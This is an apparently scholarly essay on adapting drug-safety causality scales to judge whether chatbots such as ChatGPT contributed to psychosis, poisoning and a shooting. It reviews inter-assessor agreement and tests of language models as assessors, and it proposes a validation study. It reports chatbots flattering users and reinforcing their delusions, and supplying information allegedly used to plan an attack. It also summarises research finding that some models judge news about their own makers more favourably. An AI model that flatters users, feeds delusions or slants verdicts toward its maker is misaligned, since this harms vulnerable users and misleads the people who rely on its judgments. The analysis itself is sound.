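| Question | Answer for ChatGPT | Strain counts | Strain does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous conclusive reports | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Event after exposure | Yes | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | Don't know, as he kept using it in hospital | 0 | 0 |
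| 4. Return on restarting | Don't know, for the same reason | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Alternative causes | Disputed | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Return on placebo | Don't know | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic concentration | Don't know | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Worse with a higher dose | Don't know | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Similar reaction before | No, everyday use had caused no trouble | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | Yes, staff observed his condition | +1 | +1 |
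| Total | | 2 | 5 |
| Category | | Possible | Probable |

A single answer moves the total by 3 points. His doctors would presumably choose the right-hand column, since they describe him as merely going through a stressful time. Most people with a thesis to finish and seriously ill parents don't become manic, but a first episode of bipolar disorder could also explain his illness, so "don't know" seems the fairest answer. That gives a total of 3, or "possible".

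The "probable" total also conflicts with the scale's definitions. Naranjo and colleagues defined a probable reaction as one confirmed by withdrawal, and the student's case included no withdrawal. He can still match Ms. A's higher score because having no other cause is worth 3 points, the same as a recovery and a relapse together.

An assessor might be able to use his log to answer the question about dose. After the trip on which his family first noticed a change, he saw a psychologist from time to time and seemed to be improving slightly. He got worse again in the week before his admission. If he wrote to ChatGPT less while he was improving and more before he got worse, the assessor could add a point, although the illness might have caused the change in use.

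### Three links instead of one total

Naranjo and colleagues expected that special circumstances might require minor modifications to their scale. AI cases require bigger ones. In the case of the man who ate bromide, an assessor who entered ChatGPT as the drug might add a point for the bromide in his blood, under the question about toxic concentrations. But the bromide level helps show only that bromide harmed him, not what ChatGPT wrote or whether that led him to buy the bromide.

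The scale below keeps these steps separate. It is an untested illustration that borrows its categories from the WHO-UMC system. The assessor grades three links.

| Link | What the assessor judges | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output link, from system to output | Did the system give this person the output in question? | Logs, version and settings, replay tests |
| Influence link, from output to belief or act | Would the person have believed or done the same thing, at the same time, without it? | Messages before and after it, diaries, purchases, witnesses, other sources of the idea |
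| Harm link, from belief or act to harm | Would the harm have come as early and been as severe without that belief or act? | Medical records, other causes, the course of the illness |

Each link gets one of five grades.

| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | A direct record or a specific test establishes the link, and no other explanation is plausible. |
| Probable | The timing fits, and other explanations are less convincing. |
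| Possible | The timing fits, but another explanation is about as convincing. |
| Unlikely | The timing does not fit, or another explanation is much more convincing. |
| Unassessable | The records are missing or contradictory, and nobody can improve them. |

The assessor grades each link as if the earlier ones held, and the overall verdict can be no stronger than the lowest grade. If ChatGPT never mentioned bromide, even clear evidence that bromide caused the psychosis wouldn't show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

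The cap is a maximum, because doubts about separate links add up. Suppose "probable" means about 70%. If one link is probable and the other two are certain, the whole chain is about 70% probable. With two probable links, the figure falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and with three it falls to 34%. An assessor who finds two or more links no better than probable should therefore lower the verdict to "possible". One unlikely link makes the whole verdict "unlikely", even if other links can't be assessed. If no link is unlikely, one unassessable link makes the case unassessable.

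The output link compares the system with no system. A replay test can help answer the separate question of whether a safer version would have replied differently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which replacing a chatbot's first concerning reply with a calmer one made its next reply safer. An assessor who finds one harmful output should therefore look for an earlier one that led to it.

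A conversation log alone should not raise the influence link above "possible". Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users can write similar things in very different states. A user who types "I believe you" may be convinced, joking or playing a part. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a purchase, a diary entry or a relative's observation from the time, could raise the influence link further.

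Morrin also points out that people can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, through compulsive use, disrupted sleep or withdrawal from other people. The assessor should then treat the long conversation as the output and the sleepless night as the act. If a chatbot could have done harm by more than one route, the assessor gives each route its own three grades and bases the verdict on the best-supported route.

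### Started, worsened or merely accompanied

The verdict doesn't show how much of the harm the system accounts for, so the assessor also records the system's role, using three possibilities set out by Sarma, one of Ms. A's psychiatrists. The system may have started the episode, worsened it (which here includes bringing it on sooner) or accompanied it without contributing.

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Boston hospital, describes four roles that he and two co-authors think a chatbot can play in psychosis. As a catalyst, it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis. As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone who has such a history. As a co-author, it builds a story with the user that encourages risky actions. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor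 Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot reinforced his claim to be an assassin. As an object, the chatbot is what the delusion is about.

The object role is closest to "accompanied". Torous imagines someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking away the chatbot would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

The distinction between catalyst and amplifier depends partly on the patient's history, which is a poor guide to what the chatbot did. Torous also imagines a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. He calls this chatbot an amplifier. But if the patient would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot started the new episode, though not the illness.

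Bergson and colleagues applied the four roles to their 28 Vanderbilt patients, using a rating system that they acknowledge is not clinically validated. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, a catalyst in three, an object of the delusion in six and a co-author in none. One case fitted none of the roles. They had chosen all 28 patients because chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis, but a chatbot can be the object of a delusion without making anything worse. An assessor would still have to ask what would have happened without the chatbot in the six object cases.

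Sometimes nobody will be able to tell which role the system played. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that it may be hard to tell in an individual case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one already emerging. "Started or worsened" is an acceptable entry in such cases, because either would mean that the system contributed.

### Grading the records

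A verdict of "possible" can mean that the assessor read everything and still found two good explanations, or that there was hardly anything to read. Readers can tell which if the verdict comes with an evidence grade.

| Grade | Records |
|---|---|
| A | A complete log that the provider has verified, with the version, settings and stored memory, plus medical records |
| B | A log from the person or family that covers the period in question, plus medical records |
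| C | Parts of a log plus medical records, or a full log without them |
| D | No log, but an account from the person or relatives and medical, police or inquest records |
| E | Press accounts or untested allegations, even if they quote parts of a log |

An assessor who knows about Austin Gordon's death only from news coverage of his mother's complaint has grade E evidence. The grade would rise to B if the assessor obtained the full conversations and the notes of his therapist and psychiatrist.

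*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also sorts evidence into tiers, but for estimates of how many people AI has harmed rather than for single cases. Its top tier is for figures directly from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings or drug-safety registries. Such sources rarely exist for AI harms, so the framework draws on public incident databases, which collect news reports.

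The news reports provide limited information. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. It recorded the main type of evidence and the causal wording for 61 of the articles.

| Main evidence | Articles | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear |
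|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Family testimony | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Several sources | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Police or medical documents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents. Of the five articles that used the strongest wording, "caused", two relied on family testimony and only one on chat logs. Five articles are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader can't judge the strength of the evidence from a journalist's choice of verb.

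These figures count articles, so a famous case counts several times. The review's abstract describes 35 suicide deaths and 12 psychiatric hospitalisations among its "cases", a total of 47, but the whole review has only 36 cases. Lawsuits also affect which cases become famous. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

The articles' omissions matter more for a causal judgment. In 38 of the 71, the person's mental health history was unreported or unknown. Only four explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, while 57 did not. Torous cautions that press reports may lack medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

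A careless assessor could give points for these omissions. Suppose an article says that a man became psychotic after weeks of chatbot use, reproduces some screenshots and mentions no other possible cause. The assessor gives 2 Naranjo points for the timing, 2 for having no alternative causes and 1 for the screenshots as objective evidence. The total is 5, or "probable". But the correct answer on alternative causes is "don't know", and the screenshots are evidence of the conversation, not of the psychosis. Without those 3 points, the case scores 2, which is only "possible".

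The same article would get grade E on the adapted scale. If the man's log and medical notes exist but the assessor has not seen them, the right verdict is "conditional", a category from the WHO-UMC system.

### The three cases on the adapted scale

The table grades ChatGPT's part in the psychosis or mania that put each person in hospital. For Ms. A, it covers only the first episode.

| | Ms. A | Danish student | Bromide case |
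|---|---|---|---|
| Output link | Certain | Certain | Probable |
| Influence link | Probable | Probable | Probable |
| Harm link | Possible | Possible | Certain |
| Verdict | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Role, if it contributed | Started or worsened | Started or worsened | Started |
| Evidence grade | B | B | D |

#### Ms. A

The logs contain the encouraging replies, so the output link is certain. This holds even though Ms. A had asked for some of the encouragement, because the comparison is with having no chatbot, and without one she would have received no replies.

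The influence link is probable. Her conviction grew during the conversation, and a few hours later hospital staff recorded the same belief about her brother, along with a new belief that ChatGPT was testing her. The link is not certain because the belief about her brother may have begun before the conversation.

The harm link is the weakest. Ms. A might have become psychotic that week without the belief about her brother, because she was short of sleep and taking a stimulant. The other route, through the night she spent awake with the chatbot, is no stronger. Its influence link is only possible, because early illness could also have kept her awake.

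Her relapse needs its own verdict. Pierre and colleagues report that the new delusions arose largely without encouraging replies, so the relapse gives little support to the claim that such replies made her ill. The influence link on that route is unlikely, which makes the verdict unlikely as well. The sleep route is also unlikely, because this time she lost sleep to air travel. The evidence grade drops to D because the log review that Pierre and colleagues describe covers the period before the first admission.

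#### The Danish student

His psychiatrist read the full log, so the output link is certain here too. The influence link is probable because the delusions took shape in the conversation and he then acted on them. He and ChatGPT both called his secret resistance movement "the Herd", and ChatGPT connected his thoughts with events in the news. He later wrote to politicians and spent two days in the grounds of parliament, until the security service asked him to leave.

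The grade for the harm link is "possible" because a first episode of bipolar disorder under strain would explain the mania about as well as the chatbot does, and he began to improve while he was still writing to ChatGPT. The strain lowers the grade only if it would have made him just as ill at the same time without the chatbot, whereas on the Naranjo scale it would move the verdict up or down by a whole category.

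The evidence linking his chatbot use to the harm would be stronger if the last pages of his diary showed no sign of illness, or if he stayed well for several years under similar pressure without heavy chatbot use.

The verdict also depends on how the assessor describes the harm. If the harm were only the two days at parliament, the harm link would be close to certain, since he went there because of what he believed about the stock market. The verdict would rise to "probable". An assessor who wanted a stronger verdict could get one by defining the harm more narrowly, so the assessor should write down the harm before grading any link.

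#### The bromide case

The harm link is strongest in this case. The man's blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, and he recovered after he stopped taking bromide. Doctors had also given him the antipsychotic risperidone, which could account for the recovery, but PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* reports that the doctors weaned him off it before he left hospital and that he remained stable at follow-up. Bromide itself would score 8 on the Naranjo questions, 1 point short of "definite", because nobody gave it to him again.

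The evidence of what ChatGPT told the man is much weaker, since no one has the conversation. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, and his doctors got a similar answer when they asked ChatGPT. This makes it probable that ChatGPT named bromide, but not that it recommended eating it.

The influence link is probable as well. He had already decided to give up chloride, but bromide is an unusual choice, and he bought it after the consultation. He might instead have got the idea from another website.

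Two links are at most probable, so the verdict drops to "possible". That fits the 50% that the earlier hypothetical figures gave for this case.

All three cases get the same verdict, "possible", but different records could change it. For Ms. A and the student, a log verified by OpenAI would raise the evidence grade to A but leave the verdict unchanged, because the doubt concerns their illness. In the bromide case, recovering one conversation could make the output link certain and raise the verdict to "probable". This could happen even if the man had asked about cleaning and ChatGPT had answered correctly, as long as he ate bromide because of the answer, since a correct answer can still contribute to a poisoning.

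## Whether assessors agree, and whether they are right

A second assessor might grade Ms. A, the Danish student or the bromide case differently, even with the same records. Nobody seems to have measured how often assessors using a scale for AI harm would disagree. Drug-safety researchers have often measured this for their own methods, usually with a statistic called kappa.

### What kappa measures

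Two assessors who agree on 80 of 100 cases seem to be doing well, but they would agree on some cases even if they were guessing. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the assessors agree on every case and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each assessor uses each verdict. In this invented example, both pairs of assessors agree on 80 of 100 cases.

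| | Mixed verdicts | Mostly "possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "probable" | 40 | 2 |
| Both choose "possible" | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first chooses "probable" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second chooses "probable" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the left column, each assessor uses each verdict half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. In the right column, each assessor chooses "possible" 88 times out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. The second pair agree mainly because both choose "possible" so often. When the first assessor chooses "probable", the second does so only 2 times out of 12.

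All three cases were rated "possible" on the adapted scale. If most AI cases are too, assessors could agree on nearly all of them without being able to tell a strong case from a weak one.

### How well drug assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues reported kappas of 0.69 to 0.86 between pairs of assessors who used their scale. According to Mouton and colleagues, the same assessors' kappas had been 0.21 to 0.37 without it. Mouton and colleagues also cite two later studies in which the scale produced no better agreement than unaided judgement.

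Early results for the Liverpool tool were similarly good. When Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors grade 40 children's cases, kappa was 0.45 with the Naranjo scale and 0.48 with the Liverpool tool. On 40 new cases, it was 0.44 with Naranjo and 0.60 with Liverpool. However, the seven assessors had designed the tool together. They could not explain the improvement, but they suggest that practice may have helped and mention the risk of "group-think".

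Mouton and colleagues then tested the Liverpool tool with assessors who had not designed it. A physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two pharmacists assessed 48 drug-event pairs, each consisting of one patient's suspected reaction and one drug. For each pair, two randomly chosen assessors used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the WHO-UMC criteria, so nobody graded the same case twice. With WHO-UMC, the two assessors agreed on 34 of the 48 pairs (71%). Chance agreement would have been about 26%, so kappa was 0.61. With the Liverpool tool, they agreed on only 22 pairs, and kappa was 0.27.

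*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods on 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. The assessors were an experienced pharmacist and three pharmacy students with 12 hours of training. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, "slight" to "fair" on the conventional scale the paper used.

| Study | Assessors | Cases | Naranjo | Liverpool | WHO-UMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
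| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 7 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Not tested |
| Gallagher and colleagues, second set | 7 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 | 48 | Not tested | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 | 44 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The loosely worded WHO-UMC criteria did at least as well as the detailed questionnaires in both studies that included them. But the samples are small, and kappas from different sets of cases are hard to compare because chance agreement differs. The table is therefore limited evidence that any one method is best, but better evidence that fixed questions do not guarantee agreement.

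Much of the disagreement in the South African study came from the question about other causes. The two clinicians thought an underlying disease was an unlikely explanation in 17 of their 27 answers, but the two pharmacists thought so in only 7 of 28. Naranjo and colleagues had found the same split between professions in 1981. This question is harder to answer in an AI case, and a psychiatrist and a software engineer could easily disagree more than a doctor and a pharmacist do.

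### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two assessors who both believe that chatbots cannot cause psychosis will agree on every case, even if they are mistaken. To find out whether assessors are right, researchers need cases where the answer is known from another source. For most drug reactions no such source exists, so researchers usually compare an assessment method with expert consensus or with another method. If the experts share a mistake, a method that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

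In *Comparison of the Liverpool Causality Assessment Tool versus the Naranjo Scale*, Abuzgaia and Rieder (2022) reviewed the charts of 529 patients with suspected reactions whose doctors had checked the suspicion with laboratory tests or by giving the drug again. They counted any verdict of "possible" or higher as a yes. The patient numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Verdict | Real reaction | No reaction | Share that were real |
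|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, "possible" or higher | 176 | 340 | 34% |
| Liverpool, "unlikely" | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| Naranjo, "possible" or higher | 147 | 302 | 33% |
| Naranjo, "doubtful" | 34 | 46 | 43% |

About 34% of all patients had real reactions, so a Liverpool verdict of "possible" or higher gave the doctors almost no information. Patients rated "doubtful" on the Naranjo scale were, if anything, more likely than the others to have had a real reaction. A cut-off at "possible" is lenient, and one at "probable" might have worked better. But the result is a good reason not to read "possible" as mild support for a causal claim, including in the three AI cases.

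Placebo groups in drug trials also provide cases where the right answer is known, because a drug cannot have harmed someone who never took it. Yet *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* estimates that almost half of the patients in these groups had adverse events that someone attributed to the drug. Some of these attributions may have been partly right, since untreated patients had fewer such events, which suggests that expecting side effects from the drug brought some of them on.

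### Language models as assessors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million reports of suspected drug harm in 2025, far more than experts can assess one by one. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to assess them.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (2025), Abate, Poncato and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and told them to follow the WHO's vaccine procedure. Median agreement with a human expert across the questions was 71% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Gemini, compared with 94% between two human experts. The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 65 of the 150 cases, Gemini answered that the illness had begun within a plausible time, which should have led directly to a verdict of "consistent" with causation,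 but it gave a different verdict.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, on 337 WHO-UMC assessments. The best agreement with the majority verdict of three experts was a kappa of 0.64. But when the experts chose "possible", the best model configuration agreed only 28% of the time. It chose "unlikely" in 41% of those assessments and "probable" in 32%. A model with this weakness would be least reliable on cases like the three involving AI.

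The experts reached their own kappa of 0.76 only after practice. They missed their target for agreement in a first pilot, discussed their differences, and met it in a second. Such training makes verdicts more consistent, but it could also spread one expert's mistake to the other two. In Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, two human assessors agreed on every question in all 150 cases. This is surprising given how often other experts disagree, and it may mean that the reports held too little information for the assessors' answers to differ.

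The latest attempt divides the work among four AI agents. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, from October 2026, reports that the system matched the experts' final Naranjo category for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. It compares this with *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, in which tuning a model's settings raised agreement from 45% to 72%.

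MARCA's results for single questions show why kappa is needed:

| Naranjo question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 96.8% | 0.49 |
| Alternative causes | 85.4% | 0.27 |
| Objective evidence | 96.8% | 0.92 |

Agreement was the same for timing and objective evidence. But most reports lacked treatment dates, so nearly all the timing scores were 0, which made agreement easy. On five other questions, agreement was 100% because every score was 0. The question about alternative causes was the hardest for the agents, as it had been for the pharmacists and clinicians.

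The system was also less independent than its name suggests, because a junior human assessor turned the agents' summaries and reasons into scores. Apparently the same person had drafted the expert scores used for comparison, which could have inflated the agreement. One of the agents' rules would also be a problem in AI cases, because it classes every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom. Ms. A's psychosis, for example, would get no point for objective evidence.

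Language models may be better at choosing the most likely cause from several drugs than at grading how likely one drug is to have caused harm. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked models to pick the most likely cause in reports listing 2 to 11 drugs. They removed the labels showing which drug the original reporter had suspected and shuffled the order of the drugs. The models chose a drug that the experts also suspected in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the original reporters. The experts had named more than one suspect in 28 of the 45 cases that counted, which made it easier to match them.

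All of these studies score a model by its agreement with people, so none could show that a model was more accurate than the experts.

### When a model judges its own maker's product

If an assessor asks ChatGPT whether ChatGPT contributed to a death, the model's maker has a stake in the answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this kind of bias by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated stories about their own makers more favourably than other stories, relative to how other companies' models treated the same stories. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

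One of the study's examples comes close to a causality assessment. GPT-5.5 was given a blog post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical training posts. It replied that the evidence did not support the headline and advised against any action directed at OpenAI. That could have been a fair reading of the post. The study needed thousands of answers because nobody can detect the bias from a single one.

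Finke and Casper studied news stories rather than case files, and did not test whether the bias affects causal verdicts. If it does, that would matter for the OECD's incident monitor, which uses OpenAI's models to sort news about AI, including news about ChatGPT. In the note on Luca Walker's death, the error went against OpenAI, so any bias may not always favour the maker.

An assessor could measure any bias a model has about its maker's product by giving the model the same case file twice, once with the real product name and once with a competitor's, and comparing the verdicts over many cases. Removing the name is sensible but may not be enough, since a model might recognise its maker's product from the style of the replies. Using models from several companies would also help, although a competitor's model may have a bias of its own.

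Recording whether the model mentions its conflict of interest is also useful. *Value Leakage (2026)* describes a check in which a second model decides whether the first model's answer acknowledges that its relationship to the company may bias it. Such an acknowledgement would alert the reader to the possible bias but would not correct the verdict.

Human assessors can have the same conflict of interest. One of the two assessors in the study by Heckmann and colleagues worked for Novo Nordisk, and the sampled drugs included semaglutide, which the company makes.

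### A study that would test a scale for AI harm

To test whether a scale like the adapted one works, researchers would need cases with known answers. One possible design uses 300 case files of four kinds.

| Case files | Number | Did the chatbot contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people whom the chatbot harmed | 100 | Yes |
| Simulated people whose illness it did not affect | 100 | No |
| Decoys, made from records of real patients who fell ill before ChatGPT existed | 50 | No |
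| Real patients who used chatbots | 50 | Unknown |

For the simulated cases, the researchers write a computer model of a person whose daily risk of psychosis depends on sleep, drugs, stress and what the chatbot writes. They simulate the same year twice with the same random events, once with the chatbot and once without. If the person becomes ill only in the run with the chatbot, or becomes ill sooner or more severely in that run, the chatbot contributed. The researchers then turn the run with the chatbot into a case file with a chat log, hospital notes and a family's account, including the gaps such records usually have. They know from the other run what would have happened without the chatbot.

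These answers are true only in the simulated world. If the model's designers assume that flattery does more damage than lost sleep, assessors who share that belief will score well whether or not it is true of real people. Several teams with different assumptions should therefore build the models, and the study should report results for each model separately.

The decoys avoid this problem because their medical facts are real. With permission, the researchers would take the records of someone who became psychotic in 2015, move the dates forward by ten years and add an invented chat log. Some logs would be dull, and others full of praise and agreement with the patient's delusions. The chatbot cannot have contributed to the illness, so every verdict of "probable" would be a mistake. Afterwards, the researchers should ask the assessors which files they thought were decoys, because the test fails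 if the assessors can tell.

Twelve assessors would grade the files, including psychiatrists, drug-safety specialists and people who know how chatbots work. They would not know how many files of each kind there were or which company made the chatbot. Each assessor would grade 100 files, after practising on separate ones. Four assessors would grade each file, two using the full log and two using only the kind of excerpts that appear in a newspaper. As in Mouton and colleagues' study, nobody would see the same case twice.

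Three hundred files should be enough to measure agreement. Ha and colleagues calculated that they needed 292 assessments to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a kappa of 0.50 from one of 0.30. The 50 real cases would be used only to measure agreement, since nobody knows the right answers for them.

Comparing the two versions of each file would show whether full logs are worth the trouble of getting them. If the logs help, assessors who read them should blame the chatbot more often in cases where it contributed to the harm and less often in cases where it did not. If they blame it more often in both kinds of case, the logs may only be making them more suspicious. This is a real risk, because a flattering conversation is disturbing to read even if it did no harm.

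The study should also report how much a verdict changes the odds that the chatbot contributed. Suppose assessors choose "probable" or higher for 60% of the cases in which it contributed and 15% of those in which it did not. (With 150 cases in the second group, the margin of error on the 15% is about 6 percentage points.) A verdict of "probable" or higher then multiplies the odds by 4. In this study, where the chatbot contributed in 100 of the 250 cases with known answers, 73% of these verdicts would be correct. If it contributed in only 1 of every 10 cases that assessors see in practice, 31% would be correct.

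Language models could grade the same 300 files, with the product names swapped in half of the runs. The researchers could then see whether a different name changes a model's verdict and, because they know most of the answers, could usually tell which verdict was right.

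## Harms that the scale cannot grade well

Even assessors who did well in such a study would struggle to grade some kinds of harm. The adapted scale works best when a system produces one output, a person acts on it, and nothing else would have led to the same act. Many AI cases lack at least one of these features.

### Exposures that the person helps to write

A patient cannot change what is in a tablet, but Ms. A's messages shaped ChatGPT's replies, which then influenced what she typed next. An assessor can still ask what would have happened to her without ChatGPT, but working out what any one reply added is harder because each reply depended partly on what she had typed.

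Causal models have the same problem. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers only models without feedback, in which no two variables affect each other. "Ms. A's messages" and "ChatGPT's replies" do affect each other, so such a model can't include both as single variables. The best solution is to give each message and reply its own variable. Her fifth message can then affect ChatGPT's fifth reply, and that reply can affect her sixth message, but nothing affects an earlier message. Halpern mentions time-indexed variables of this kind, though for a much simpler example.

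An assessor would run a replay test on each reply after which the person's beliefs or behaviour changed. If Ms. A had asked only whether her brother had left traces online, and ChatGPT added that she could build an AI that talked like him, that addition would be ChatGPT's part. The test does not divide the harm into shares, since her message and the reply may both have been necessary.

Other users also influence the exposure. Ezell and colleagues point out that people may give positive feedback to answers that are agreeable rather than correct, and that training on this feedback can make a model more flattering. Some of the flattery Ms. A received may therefore have resulted from other users' approval of earlier replies, and no chat log would show this influence.

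### Deliberate acts between output and harm

Unlike a rash, a shooting depends on someone's decision. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about times, places, guns and ammunition. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty.

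ChatGPT contributed to the attack if, without its answers, the attack would not have happened, would have come later or would have harmed fewer people. In that case the gunman was not the only cause, though he can still be fully to blame.

People's intuitions about such cases do not closely follow the counterfactual. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to read a story in which a user and an AI system both played a part in hacking bank accounts, and to rate from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses.

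| Who chose what | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI system the method | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI system chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

When the user chose both, participants rated the user about 20 points higher. Yet their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user or without the AI system did not differ significantly. Something other than the counterfactual must have affected their causal ratings, and Carro and Lagnado suggest it was the AI system's lack of autonomy. When they swapped the roles, participants judged the human more causal than the AI system even for the same action.

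The participants were members of the public judging a fictional theft, so trained assessors may do better. Still, an assessor who grades by intuition will probably underrate an AI system's contribution whenever a person gave the orders. The assessor can partly correct for this by answering two questions in writing. Would the person have decided to act without the output? If so, would the act have done as much harm? In the FSU case, the answers could be yes to the first and no to the second, if the gunman had already decided to attack but learned from ChatGPT when the campus was busiest. Messages, searches and purchases from before the conversation would help answer the first question. Courts have their own rules for intervening acts.

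The person between the AI system and the harm may also be an official who is supposed to check the system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice recognition software that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English test for immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Human reviewers then classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and the rest as questionable. The government cancelled visas based on the results. The reviewers cleared nobody, so their involvement is poor evidence that the decisions were independent of the software. An assessor should find out how often reviewers overrule a system before treating their judgment as a separate cause.

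### Information available elsewhere

OpenAI responded to Joshi's lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT had given facts available "broadly across public sources on the internet". Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a similar argument. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), from another lawsuit over the same shooting, alleges the opposite, that Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT.

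Suppose the gunman needed the information, and that if ChatGPT had refused, he would have found it with a search engine a minute later. By the test "without it, no harm", ChatGPT did not contribute. If he had used the search engine first, with ChatGPT as a backup, then by the same test the search engine would not have contributed either. Whichever source he used, the test would not count it as a cause, even though it gave him information he needed and used. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause produces the harm before a backup can.

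In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even without her throw.

The definition that Halpern developed from his earlier work with Judea Pearl has three conditions. The supposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. There must be some set of other facts such that, if they stayed as they really were and the cause had been different, the outcome would not have occurred. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous. In symbols, the second condition is:

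(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*

Here *M* is the causal model, *u* the background circumstances, *X* the supposed cause, *x*′ a different value for it, and *φ* the outcome. *W* is the set of facts held fixed, and *w* is their actual values. When *W* is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause.

To judge whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. To judge whether the chatbot contributed to the harm, we likewise hold fixed the fact that the person did not get the information from a search.

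| | Chatbot answers | Search supplies the information | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot refuses, person searches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot refuses, search held at "no" | No | No | No |

The chatbot's answer fails the ordinary test in the second row. It satisfies Halpern's condition in the third row, so it was an actual cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the same rock example and states explicitly that an assessor may hold facts fixed only at their actual values. Billy's throw therefore does not count as a cause, because Suzy's rock hit the bottle and the assessor may not assume that it missed.

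However, the third row describes an odd world in which someone who would have searched does not. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) raises this objection to the rock example, because in the model Billy cannot miss an intact bottle, but then he does.

Another of Halpern's examples shows why this matters. An engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a separate variable for each track, its equations match those for the chatbot and the search engine, and flipping the switch counts as a cause of the arrival. Most people would reject that conclusion. Halpern avoids it by excluding imagined worlds that are less normal than what really happened, such as one where the switch points left but the train stays off the left-hand track.

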